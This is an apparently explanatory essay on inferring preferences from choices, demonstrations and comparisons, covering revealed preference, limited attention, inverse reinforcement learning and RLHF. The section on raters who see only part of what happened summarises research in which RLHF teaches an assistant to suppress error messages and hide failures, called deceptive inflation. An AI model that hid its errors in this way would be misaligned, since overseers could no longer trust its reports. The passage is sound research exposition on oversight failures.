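The usual reply to Sen is that the guest faced a different option each time an apple was offered, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. A ranking that puts taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third fits both choices. Described this way, neither menu contains the other, so the contraction property doesn't apply. Thoma treats coffee and tea in much the same way.

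Redescribing options can make any behaviour look consistent. An analyst can include the whole menu in the description of each option, so that soup-instead-of-omelette and soup-instead-of-curry count as different dishes. No option then appears on two menus, so no set of choices can be inconsistent across them. The philosopher John Broome illustrated the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can escape the cycle by saying that staying at home is cowardly only when he could have gone mountaineering. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits Broome with pointing out that this strategy can empty the requirements of rationality of content. A robot with the same freedom could fit every dinner Ana has chosen without being able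 to predict what she will choose tomorrow.

Broome suggested two limits. An analyst could treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, the analyst could draw any distinctions but require people to be indifferent between outcomes unless they have a rational ground for preferring one. Either way, somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable before checking whether they are consistent. The philosopher James Dreier would instead accept the finer description only if Maurice himself really cares what he is turning down. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that decision theory cannot settle the matter, because it assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the person.

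*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) leaves the options as they are and adds a separate list of choices that a norm forbids. For the guest, the list has one entry, taking y from {x, y}. A ranking now only has to place what she chose at least as high as the other permitted options. She had one permitted option with the small basket, so we can't infer her preferences from that choice. Her choice from the larger basket shows that she likes apples. But the method doesn't restrict where the norms come from, so an analyst can again explain any choice by listing everything the person didn't choose as forbidden.

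Baccelli and Mongin want anyone who redescribes options to develop the new description into a proper theory, using the existing tools of decision theory. They find that Sen's examples meet this requirement imperfectly, because the consistency conditions still hold, but only trivially.

For a builder, a more practical limit is that two rules can fit the same choices but predict different ones later. The guest's choices fit the rule "never take the last of anything", but they also fit "take your second favourite, unless two things tie for first". Bossert and Suzumura consider a basket with one apple and one orange. A guest who likes apples best would take neither under the first rule and the orange under the second. Taking the orange is not obviously polite, since the other guests may prefer oranges. Seeing her choose from that basket once would be enough for the robot to know which rule to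 keep.

### Assuming the wrong menu

A robot can misjudge a person's preferences if it is wrong about which options she noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She doesn't notice that the shop also has a larger, cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

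Repeated purchases make this worse. Suppose β = 1 and the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the expensive packet is worth one point more to her than the cheap one or one point less. If she noticed only the expensive packet, she would have bought it in either case, so her purchase is no evidence of which she prefers. The robot still becomes 73 percent sure that she prefers the expensive packet after one purchase, and more than 99 percent sure after five.

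Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test different errors about which options a person had. On each of four 20-by-20 grids, a simulated person tried to reach a goal in one corner. Some squares held lava, and every step carried a penalty. She demonstrated the best route in the set available to her. A robot then inferred her reward function twice, once assuming her actual set of routes and once assuming a wrong one. Regret measures how much worse the robot did, by her true reward function, when it assumed the wrong set. In the table, "the best route" means the best one in either set.

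| Error in the robot's set | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a typical mistake didn't change what the robot did. When the person could take the best route, the errors did little harm on average. She would take that route from either set, so swapping her set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. But the gains and losses cancel only if both versions of the mistake are equally likely, as they were in the experiment because the sets were random. Real builders may well forget broken ovens more often than they overlook working ones.

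The last row includes one case with a regret of almost 25. Such failures happen when the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad. If the robot's set omits the worse route she rejected and otherwise contains only shorter routes with less lava, her choice is the worst in the set, and the robot infers that she likes lava and long walks when she dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger assumed set, which is more likely to include the bad options that the person turned down. This wouldn't help in the peanut example. The shopper noticed only one packet and turned nothing down, so adding the other packet to the set reverses the inference. The robot also gets no warning when the set is too large, because everything Ana does will look possible. If she did something that the set excluded, the robot could detect that its assumptions were wrong and fall back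 on a safe default.

### When people notice only part of the menu

Without some assumption about attention, choices reveal no preferences, because a person may have noticed only the thing she took. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, get a long way with one assumption, that taking away an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. If Γ(S) is the set of options she notices on menu S, then

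Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

This holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, or who compares only the three cheapest suppliers.

Suppose Ana chooses soup from a menu of soup, omelette and curry, but chooses the omelette when the curry is removed. Removing the curry must have changed what she noticed, so she had noticed the curry. She chose the soup anyway, so she prefers soup to curry. This inference relies on a reversal that would be dismissed as irrational under the standard theory.

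It can also correct a conclusion that looks safe. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but she visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts cornflakes and oats there whenever it has them. The muesli and cornflakes boxes are too big to share an aisle, and granola goes in only if there is space left. With everything in stock, she buys oats. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli takes their place and she buys it. When the oats sell out too, she buys granola. The first change shows that she prefers oats to cornflakes, and the second that she prefers muesli to oats, so she must prefer muesli to cornflakes. Yet she never buys muesli while the shop has cornflakes, and she buys cornflakes when those are the only two products, so an analyst who assumed she noticed everything in stock would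 wrongly rank cornflakes above muesli.

Applied to Sen's guest, the method would wrongly imply that she prefers one apple to its twin, because removing z changed her choice from y to x. It also reveals nothing when someone's choices are perfectly consistent. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied it to an existing experiment and could recover no preferences for 63 percent of the subjects. They then assumed that everyone compares at least two options before choosing. This let them recover an average of 9 of the 45 possible rankings per person, about a third of the number they would have recovered by assuming full attention. Fewer than one percent of the subjects who fitted the original model failed to fit the stricter one.

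*A Random Attention Model* (2017) allows a person to notice different options at different times, even when the menu is the same. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) uses simulated choices to show that a further restriction on attention can rule out many wrong preference rankings, even when data are limited.

Measurements can replace some of these assumptions. Streaming services often show films in carousels, rows of titles that users swipe sideways. Researchers had borrowed assumptions from web search to model where people look in carousels, and *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) found that eye-tracking data contradicted every assumption it tested. Eye-tracking data are scarce. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) suggests using scrolling and the time a cursor rests on an item as additional evidence, and checking models against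 small eye-tracking studies.

### Measuring what people believed

People can notice an option without knowing what it is like. Caplin (2016) notes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive, which is why the robot failed to infer preferences correctly from choices between covered dishes of soup and curry.

Economists now routinely ask people what they expect. For example, the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, asks people for the percent chance that they will live to 75, instead of asking whether they think it likely. Researchers can use a number directly in a model of choice. With the covered dishes, the robot would learn from Ana's answer whether she was reaching for soup or for curry.

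Errors in the beliefs people report lead to errors in the robot's estimate of their preferences. If Ana says she is 90 percent sure that the soup is on the left, the robot will infer that she likes soup one point better. But if she acts on a belief of 70 percent, she actually likes it two points better, twice the robot's estimate. Some people answer "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea. If Ana did this, the robot would conclude that both dishes looked equally promising to her, and it could learn nothing about her tastes from her choice.

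### Raters who see only part of what happened

AI developers face the same problems. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write that learning rewards from demonstrations is limited by the assumption of complete information about the available options. This seems to be less of a problem when raters compare two answers on a screen, because those are the only options. But when an AI system browses the web or runs software, the rater may see only a fraction of what it did.

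Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in that situation. Let G(s) be the true value of everything that happened, s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing only o. The rater then compares the expected values

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if the rater had seen everything. If events fully determine what the rater sees, the trained system therefore maximises how good its work looks to the rater (V).

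In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who finds no mention of a program in the log can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −3, a hidden failure −4 and an untouched system 0. If the rater thinks the assistant hid a failure with probability p, they will value the empty log at −4p on average. This is higher than the −3 for a visible failure whenever p is below 75 percent, so a trusting rater will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

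Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The system scores better by increasing how much raters overestimate its work. Suspicion causes a different failure, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop raters underestimating its work. For example, if a rater takes silence to mean that nothing happened, the assistant may learn to print long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues analyzed the case where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They proved that if a policy is best by RLHF's standard but not truly best, it must show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would not pick.

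Knowing what raters believe helps in inferring their values, but it isn't always enough. A successful installation looks the same to a rater whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparisons reveal only an average of the values of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

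They also cited two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that training with raters who saw too little or had too little time had produced deceptive behaviour in practice. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes treating feedback as a judgement of what the rater thought had happened. In one experiment it describes, people watching a video believed that a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Under the proposal, their approval should count in favour of grasping, not of the movement they saw. To keep this manageable, the proposal describes a belief by how strongly the rater thinks each of a set of features was present, but somebody still has to find out what raters believe.

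### What to record

A record of a purchase should include the other goods in stock, their prices and the option of buying nothing. Including that last option can help separate what people notice from what they prefer, which *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) does using a default that takes no effort to consider. The record should also include the order of the options. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks A only because A's file is on top. If the files sometimes arrive in a different order, and the record shows this, an observer can learn that the choice depended on the order.

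The robot should also note what Ana scrolled past, whether the oven worked, who else was at the table and how much food was left. It can ask what she expects a dish to taste like before she tries it, since she may misremember her expectation afterwards. It can also leave the curry off the menu on randomly chosen evenings, because the attention method depends on seeing her choose with and without an option. None of this will show whether a choice was a mistake, or what she would have thought of dishes that nobody offered her.

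Developers who collect ratings of AI systems should save exactly what appeared on the rater's screen, how long the rater spent on it and what the rater could check, along with a full log of what the system did. They can then show the full log to a sample of raters and count how many change their ratings.

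## Estimating a reward function from demonstrations

Unlike picking a dish from a menu, a demonstration is a chain of choices, and each one affects what the person can do next. Suppose Ana walks to the market every Saturday and a map app records her route. She often turns into a noisy street because it leads to a park. If the app treated that turn as a one-off choice, it would infer that she likes noise.

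The app's developer wants to know what Ana values in a walk, so that the app can suggest routes in towns she has never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that accounts for her whole route. The method can predict routes well, but it is much less reliable for identifying why people take them, and this matters most when the surroundings change.

### How the estimation works

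The developer first describes Ana's surroundings as a Markov decision process. Its states are places, such as street corners, and its actions are the turns she can take. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after each action. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything else that matters, such as rain or a heavy bag. A discount factor γ sets how much Ana cares about later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90 percent as much as the same reward now.

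The long-run value of taking action a in state s, usually written Q, is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × [expected value of the next state].

If the noisy street gives Ana a reward of −2 and the park beyond it is worth 5, turning into the street has a Q of −2 + 0.9 × 5, or 2.5.

The developer then chooses a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three as standard. Under optimality, Ana always takes an action with the highest Q. Under noisy rationality, she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), which is the formula for choosing dinners with Q in place of the reward. This version calculates Q as if Ana will make no more mistakes after the current turn. The maximum-causal-entropy model uses the same formula but assumes that her later choices will be noisy too. The value of a state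 is then

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the actions available in that state.

The two noisy models can make different predictions. Suppose a left turn leads to a single path to the market, a right turn leads to a fork between two paths, and all three paths are equally good. With β = 1 and no discounting, noisy rationality gives the left-hand path a probability of 1/2 and each right-hand path 1/4, because the two turns have the same Q. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the fork adds log 2, or 0.69, to the value of turning right, so each path has a probability of 1/3. Rawat and Rust consider this an advantage of the maximum-causal-entropy model, because noisy rationality favours paths with fewer branches even when the rewards are equal. But if the two right-hand paths are opposite pavements of one street, the maximum-causal-entropy model still predicts that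 Ana will turn right two times in three, which is the logit model's usual problem with near-duplicates.

Next, the developer writes a reward function with adjustable weights, θ. A simple one scores each step of the walk as

R = θ₁ × park + θ₂ × hill + θ₃ × traffic.

For any set of weights, a computer can work out the behaviour they imply. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, recalculates each value from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the calculation settles on the same answer whatever the starting guess.

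The last step is to adjust the weights until the predicted behaviour fits the record. The usual measure of fit is the likelihood,

L(θ) = Π P(a | s, θ),

where the product runs over every turn in every recorded walk. In words, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to each turn Ana actually made, and multiplies all these probabilities together. To increase the likelihood, the developer compares totals. If Ana's walks include an average of six minutes in parks and the model's predicted walks include four, the weight on parks should go up. The developer changes the weights a little, solves for the new behaviour and compares again. The search ends when the predicted totals match Ana's for every feature, with later steps discounted in both.

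### Maximum entropy and dynamic discrete choice

The computer scientist Brian Ziebart and his colleagues reached this procedure another way. Many policies would produce the same average amounts of park, hill and traffic as Ana's walks. They chose the most random of these, meaning the one with the most entropy, because any other would build in patterns that the record doesn't support. This is the maximum-causal-entropy policy, and its weights are the ones that maximise the likelihood. In an early test on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of paths that the researchers had held back.

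Economists call their version of this model dynamic discrete choice. John Rust derived it in the 1980s from McFadden's model, in which people always take the best option but the analyst can't see part of each option's reward. Suppose this hidden part adds to the visible reward, follows a Gumbel distribution and is independent from one step to the next, given the visible state. People's choices then follow exactly the formula that Ziebart's group derived.

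The two accounts disagree about where the noise comes from. The maximum-entropy equations include a term that describes Ana as if she gained something from being unpredictable. In the economic account, the same term is the average value of the hidden rewards. If she sometimes detours past a bakery, the economist supposes that the detour gave her something that day, such as the smell of fresh bread. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care about entropy itself. The economic account also has a weak point, because it assumes that the hidden rewards are independent from one choice to the next, while a sore knee that the model leaves out would affect every turn of Ana's walk.

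Estimation takes a lot of computation in both fields, because the developer has to solve for behaviour again each time the weights change. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut. They estimated choice probabilities by counting how often people took each action in each state, then used these probabilities to calculate long-run values. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the developer needs to do this part of the calculation only once. However, errors in the counts carry over into the estimated weights.

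Some newer methods don't estimate transition probabilities and instead learn from the recorded moves between states. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume people's expectations match what happens. If Ana avoids a street because she wrongly thinks it floods, such a method will infer that she dislikes the street.

Zeng and colleagues apply the same likelihood to language models. The state is a user's question, and the action is an expert's answer. Their formula starts from a default policy and raises the probability of answers with higher rewards. The reward they infer for an answer therefore depends on how much more likely experts are to write it than the default policy is.

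### The Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) estimates rewards on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. To make the problem manageable, Barnes and colleagues compressed the network, split the computation geographically and found better starting values for the iterative calculation. Planners that find a single route need less computation than probabilistic policies but are less robust. The paper's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, lets developers adjust this trade-off by changing the planning horizon.

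According to Rawat and Rust, the 110 million trips in the study reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The 16 to 24 percent gain measures the quality of the routes, so it is good evidence that the reward function helps to recommend them.

The gain is weak evidence about what travellers value. Drivers may avoid a road because they dislike its traffic, think it is dangerous or don't know it exists. In all three cases, a reward function that gives the road a low score will steer the app away from it, and the routes will match what drivers do. Their reason would matter to a council deciding whether to widen the road, light it or put up a sign.

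A reward function with 360 million parameters is also hard to interpret. Rawat and Rust describe work by Liang and colleagues (2025), who trained a simple logit model to copy a deep model's choices and then read preferences from the simple model's weights. This makes the estimate easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether a different reward function would have fitted the trips equally well.

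### What unlimited data leave open

Even if the app watched Ana forever and knew the exact probability of every turn she might take, many reward functions would still fit her behaviour. Researchers call this partial identifiability. For example, in a town with 100 corners and three possible turns at each, the developer wants to know 300 rewards. The three probabilities at each corner must add up to 1, so Ana's behaviour supplies only two independent numbers per corner, or 200 in total, which is one too few for each corner.

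The missing numbers correspond to a change in the reward function called potential shaping. The developer can give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward function

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that Ana reaches next. She collects the discounted potential of each place when she arrives and pays back its full potential when she leaves.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the original function R gives Ana nothing for stopping at a café. The developer gives the café a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Under R′, Ana gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points when she enters the café and loses 5 points when she leaves one step later. The later loss is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so it cancels the gain. If she stays for another step, she loses 0.5 points for staying and 5 for leaving, and the discounted total is still zero.

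R describes a woman who doesn't care about cafés, and R′ describes one who loves arriving and hates leaving. Both functions predict the same walks, so no record of her behaviour in this town can show whether she likes cafés.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which β = 1 and the developer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that Ana takes it. If she turns right 73 percent of the time and left 27 percent, the reward is −0.31 for turning right and −1.31 for turning left. This function fits perfectly whatever she does, but the only preference it represents is for doing what she usually does.

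*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses a formula that generates every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, for tasks of fixed length in which rewards can change over time. The developer picks any value for each state at each time, and exactly one reward function produces both those values and the behaviour. To choose among these functions, Shehab and colleagues assume that a person's rewards change as few times as possible or depend on only a few features. These assumptions can be sensible, but the behaviour does not confirm them.

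Demonstrations also leave rewards ambiguous when an outcome depends on chance. Suppose a bus from Ana's corner goes to the café or the library with equal probability, and she can't tell which before boarding. The bus is worth 0 on average if arriving at the café is worth 4 points to her and arriving at the library −4, or if those values are swapped. Her decision to board depends only on the average, so it fits both cases. Skalse and Abate call a change in rewards that preserves this average S′-redistribution. The term also covers any change to the reward for something that never happens, such as crossing a bridge that is always closed. Watching Ana walk to the café would help only if the developer assumed that arriving on foot and arriving by bus are worth the same to her.

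Demonstrations may also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. As in the dinner examples, doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale is known only if β is. If Ana always takes the best action, doubling the rewards doesn't change her behaviour.

Skalse and Abate proved exactly what stays open under each model, assuming that the model is right and the data are unlimited. Their results for a reward function that the developer uses in the environment it came from are:

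| Behavioural model | What stays open | Do the data settle the best policies? | Do they settle the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes | Usually not |
| Noisy rationality, with β known | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy, with noise level known | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |

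The result for optimality assumes that the developer sees every action that ties for best. If Ana always takes one of two equally good routes, the developer can't tell that the other is just as good.

Noise in Ana's choices is useful because how often she takes a worse route shows how much worse it is. If she never took one, the developer would learn which route is best but not by how much, and would learn little about how the others compare. A wrong guess for β would change only the scale of the estimated rewards, not their ranking, but other errors in the behavioural model can be more serious.

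### Using the reward function somewhere else

The ambiguity under the two noisy models is therefore harmless for planning Ana's Saturday walks in her own town. But developers and economists often want a reward function precisely because the environment is about to change. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish drivers' car preferences under a very high tax on new cars. They predicted that lowering this tax and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, increase revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. A simple comparison of past years could not have answered the question, because the car tax had varied so little.

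Skalse and Abate proved that, under all three behavioural models, behaviour in one environment can't guarantee good decisions in another with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. Suppose the app has learned the shaped function R′ from Ana's walks, but plans new ones with γ = 0.5. It adds 4.5 points for entering the café and subtracts only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for leaving. The visit appears to be worth 2 points, so the app will send her out of her way for coffee she may not want.

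The bus causes a similar problem. If it starts going to the café every time, the trip is worth 4 points under one of the two functions that fitted Ana's behaviour and −4 under the other. Even a tiny change in the odds can matter, because the hidden rewards could be large. If the café is worth 1,000 points and the library −1,000, the bus is worth nothing when each destination has a 50 percent chance. When the café's chance rises to 51 percent, the bus is worth 20 points, or −20 if the two rewards are swapped.

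Skalse and Abate express this with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the functions that fit a person's behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, if actions affect what happens next.

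These are worst cases. A developer can exclude the extreme example by assuming that no bus ride is worth 1,000 points to Ana. But this limit on her rewards is the developer's assumption, and the recorded walks would look the same if it were false.

Potential shaping is less of a problem when only the transition probabilities change. R′ and the original reward have the same best policies in any street layout, as long as γ stays the same and the function awards the café's points when Ana arrives there. But many models attach the reward to the action and average over where it might lead. Boarding the bus would then earn 2.25 points, half of the café's 4.5. If the bus stopped going to the café, the app would still award 2.25 points for boarding, and no later loss would cancel them.

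Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the lasting reward from the potential by training a neural network for each and keeping only the reward. Rawat and Rust describe the team's test on a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs after training. An ant trained with an earlier imitation method failed completely, while another learned to crawl using the separated reward. The supporting theorem covers only cases where the outcome of every action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. In those cases, the method recovers the reward up to a constant. If rewards also depend on actions, an error in one network can offset an error in the other.

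#### Fixing the missing numbers

Economists often use an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. This supplies the one number per state that behaviour doesn't determine. Suppose Ana can end her walk at any corner by taking a taxi home, and the developer knows that her reward for doing so is 0. Under R′, her reward for taking a taxi from the café would be −5, so the developer can reject R′.

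Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used this kind of anchor to study people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can always stop, and the economists set the reward for stopping at zero. This let them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from hope for later ones, and predict how readers would respond to different prices.

A wrong anchor is hard to detect because the model will still fit the original data perfectly. Rawat and Rust report a stronger test than fit, used by Lee and colleagues and earlier by Todd and Wolpin (2006). In both studies, a model estimated from the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. However, such a result supports the model only for changes like the one in the experiment.

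### Watching people in more than one environment

Developers can replace some of these assumptions with observations made under other conditions. If the bus starts going to the café 75 percent of the time, the ride is worth 2 under a reward function that gives the café 4 points and the library −4, and −2 under the reversed function. With β = 1 and walking worth 0, Ana will board 88 percent of the time under the first function and 12 percent under the second. Observing her on a few Saturdays would probably be enough to choose between them.

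*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a result for rewards that depend on the state and action. If people with the same reward function act in two environments that differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, their behaviour identifies the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials. A wrong reward function fits the behaviour in both environments only if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces that same function. This is rarely possible unless the environments are very alike, because there are two unknown potentials for each state but an equation for every state and action.

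Two environments may not be enough if rewards depend on where an action leads. If a bus has ten possible destinations, each timetable reveals only one average of their values, so the developer would need at least ten timetables to find all ten values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) also proves that identification can fail when the person can't control some variables. For example, Ana's turns don't affect the weather, so unless the weather behaves differently in the environments the developer compares, her walks may never show how much she likes a sunny day.

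Rolland and colleagues point out that the demonstrations can also come from one person in a changing environment, if her reward function stays the same. The second environment could be the same town with roadworks, a new bridge or a revised timetable. The developer would have to check that Ana knew about the change, since otherwise she would be acting on the old transition probabilities.

Small differences help in theory but require a lot of data. If the café's share of bus trips rises only from 50 to 51 percent, the two functions predict that Ana will board 52 and 48 percent of the time. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right function would then take more than 900 opportunities to board, on average, compared with about two if the share rose to 75 percent.

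A developer who can choose the environments can narrow down the reward function much further. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that is only about representation, such as the choice of scale, from ambiguity that an experiment could remove. For a learner who can observe someone in any environment, they give an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For learners with a limited choice of environments, they propose choosing at each step the one that rules out the most reward functions.

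The logarithmic result is most relevant to simulators and laboratories, because researchers can't rebuild a town to study Ana's taste in cafés. Larian and colleagues tested a more practical version in simulation. Their method selects environments that rule out different reward functions, then selects the feedback to collect in each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to better decisions in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

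*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) discusses a proposal in which a human and a machine act together and the human can clear up the machine's uncertainty. The reward function remains ambiguous because they share a single environment, so a variety of environments is still needed.

### Testing a planned use

A developer doesn't always need the true reward function. Skalse and Abate give a precise condition for when any function that fits will do. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward function R produces, and let g(R) be the result the developer wants from it, such as a route. The use is safe if

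f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, functions that the data can't tell apart must lead to the same result.

The developer can test this by altering the fitted reward function in ways that should not change how well it predicts Ana's recorded walks. The developer can add various potentials, move reward between the possible outcomes of chance events and, if β was a guess, rescale β and the rewards together. The developer then uses each altered function as planned and compares the results.

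The developer can use the inferred reward function to recommend Ana's usual Saturday walk, because every reward function that fits her demonstrations picks the same route. It isn't a sound basis for telling advertisers that she likes cafés, because adding a potential can reverse that conclusion. Whether it can be used to plan a walk in another town depends on the town. Rawat and Rust cite work by economists showing that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits, so the developer has to check each planned use separately.

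The test can also show that the app's choices depend on the scale of the inferred rewards. Suppose the developer adds a hand-written penalty of 1 point for each minute that Ana is late. If the inferred rewards double while the penalty stays the same, lateness matters half as much relative to the inferred rewards, and the app may choose a different route. The same problem arises when an app plans a walk for two by adding Ana's rewards to someone else's.

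One disagreement between versions shows that a use depends on something the data leave open. Agreement among a hundred versions is weaker evidence, because the developer may not have tried the one that would disagree. A disagreement also helps the developer see what to find out next. For example, if two versions give opposite advice about a bus that always goes to the café, the developer could wait to see what Ana does when such a bus is running, or ask her whether she likes the café.

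## Estimating preferences from ratings and comparisons

Asking Ana whether she likes the café is quicker than waiting for the bus timetable to change. It can also reveal preferences that she can't demonstrate, such as which of two soufflés she likes better.

A short formula turns ratings and comparisons into a reward function. It assumes that each judgement reflects a preference and that the developer knows what the person was judging. Researchers have found evidence against both assumptions.

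### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in statistical terms the three stages that RLHF usually has. In the first, the developer takes a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers that people have written. This teaches the model to follow instructions. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tact there may be no single correct answer to imitate.

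In the second stage, people compare answers to the same question. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The rater prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source.

The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model. This is often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced, so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), as the score of answer y to question x. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices:

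P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

This is the noisy-rationality formula for a menu of two, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising

Σ log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer),

where the sum runs over every comparison. If the score is a weighted sum of features, such as length and politeness, the calculation is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. So if both answers in every pair are equally polite, the data can't show how much politeness is worth.

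In the third stage, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Pushed too far, this produces answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they had after the first stage, and maximise

average score − τ × KL(new policy, old policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy's probability for each answer is the old probability times exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

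### What the comparisons identify

Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of 3 to 1 equal exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the estimated difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. As with soup and omelette, the data determine only the difference, so scores of 101.1 and 100 fit as well as 1.1 and 0. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference answer, much like the economists' anchor action, makes the best-fitting reward function unique.

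Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the trained model either, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the question by the same factor. The size of the difference between the scores does matter. Suppose the old model wrote A and B equally often and nothing else. With τ = 1, the new model writes A three times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. With τ = 0.5 it writes A nine times as often, and with τ = 0.1 it almost always writes A. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

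Comparisons also don't measure the gap between kinds of answer that nobody compared. Raters normally see two answers to the same question, so the developer could add 10 points to every answer about cooking and none to answers about tax, and the scores would fit the comparisons equally well. This does no harm while the model is choosing between answers to the same question. It would matter if the developer concluded that users value cooking advice more than tax advice, or set the assistant to stay silent whenever its best score fell below zero. The same problem can arise within a single question. If raters compare soups only with soups and cakes only with cakes, the reward model will still score both, but the gap between a soup's score and a cake's comes from how the model generalises.

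As with a route that Ana always takes, a unanimous vote shows which answer is better but not by how much. A difference of 5 points predicts 99.3 percent agreement, and a difference of 50 fits the unanimous vote only slightly better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why the size of the difference can matter. In their example, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 points or win a prize. People who never make mistakes will rank the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 points or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. To learn whether it is, the developer would have to ask people to compare the risky action itself with the safe one.

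### Ratings or comparisons

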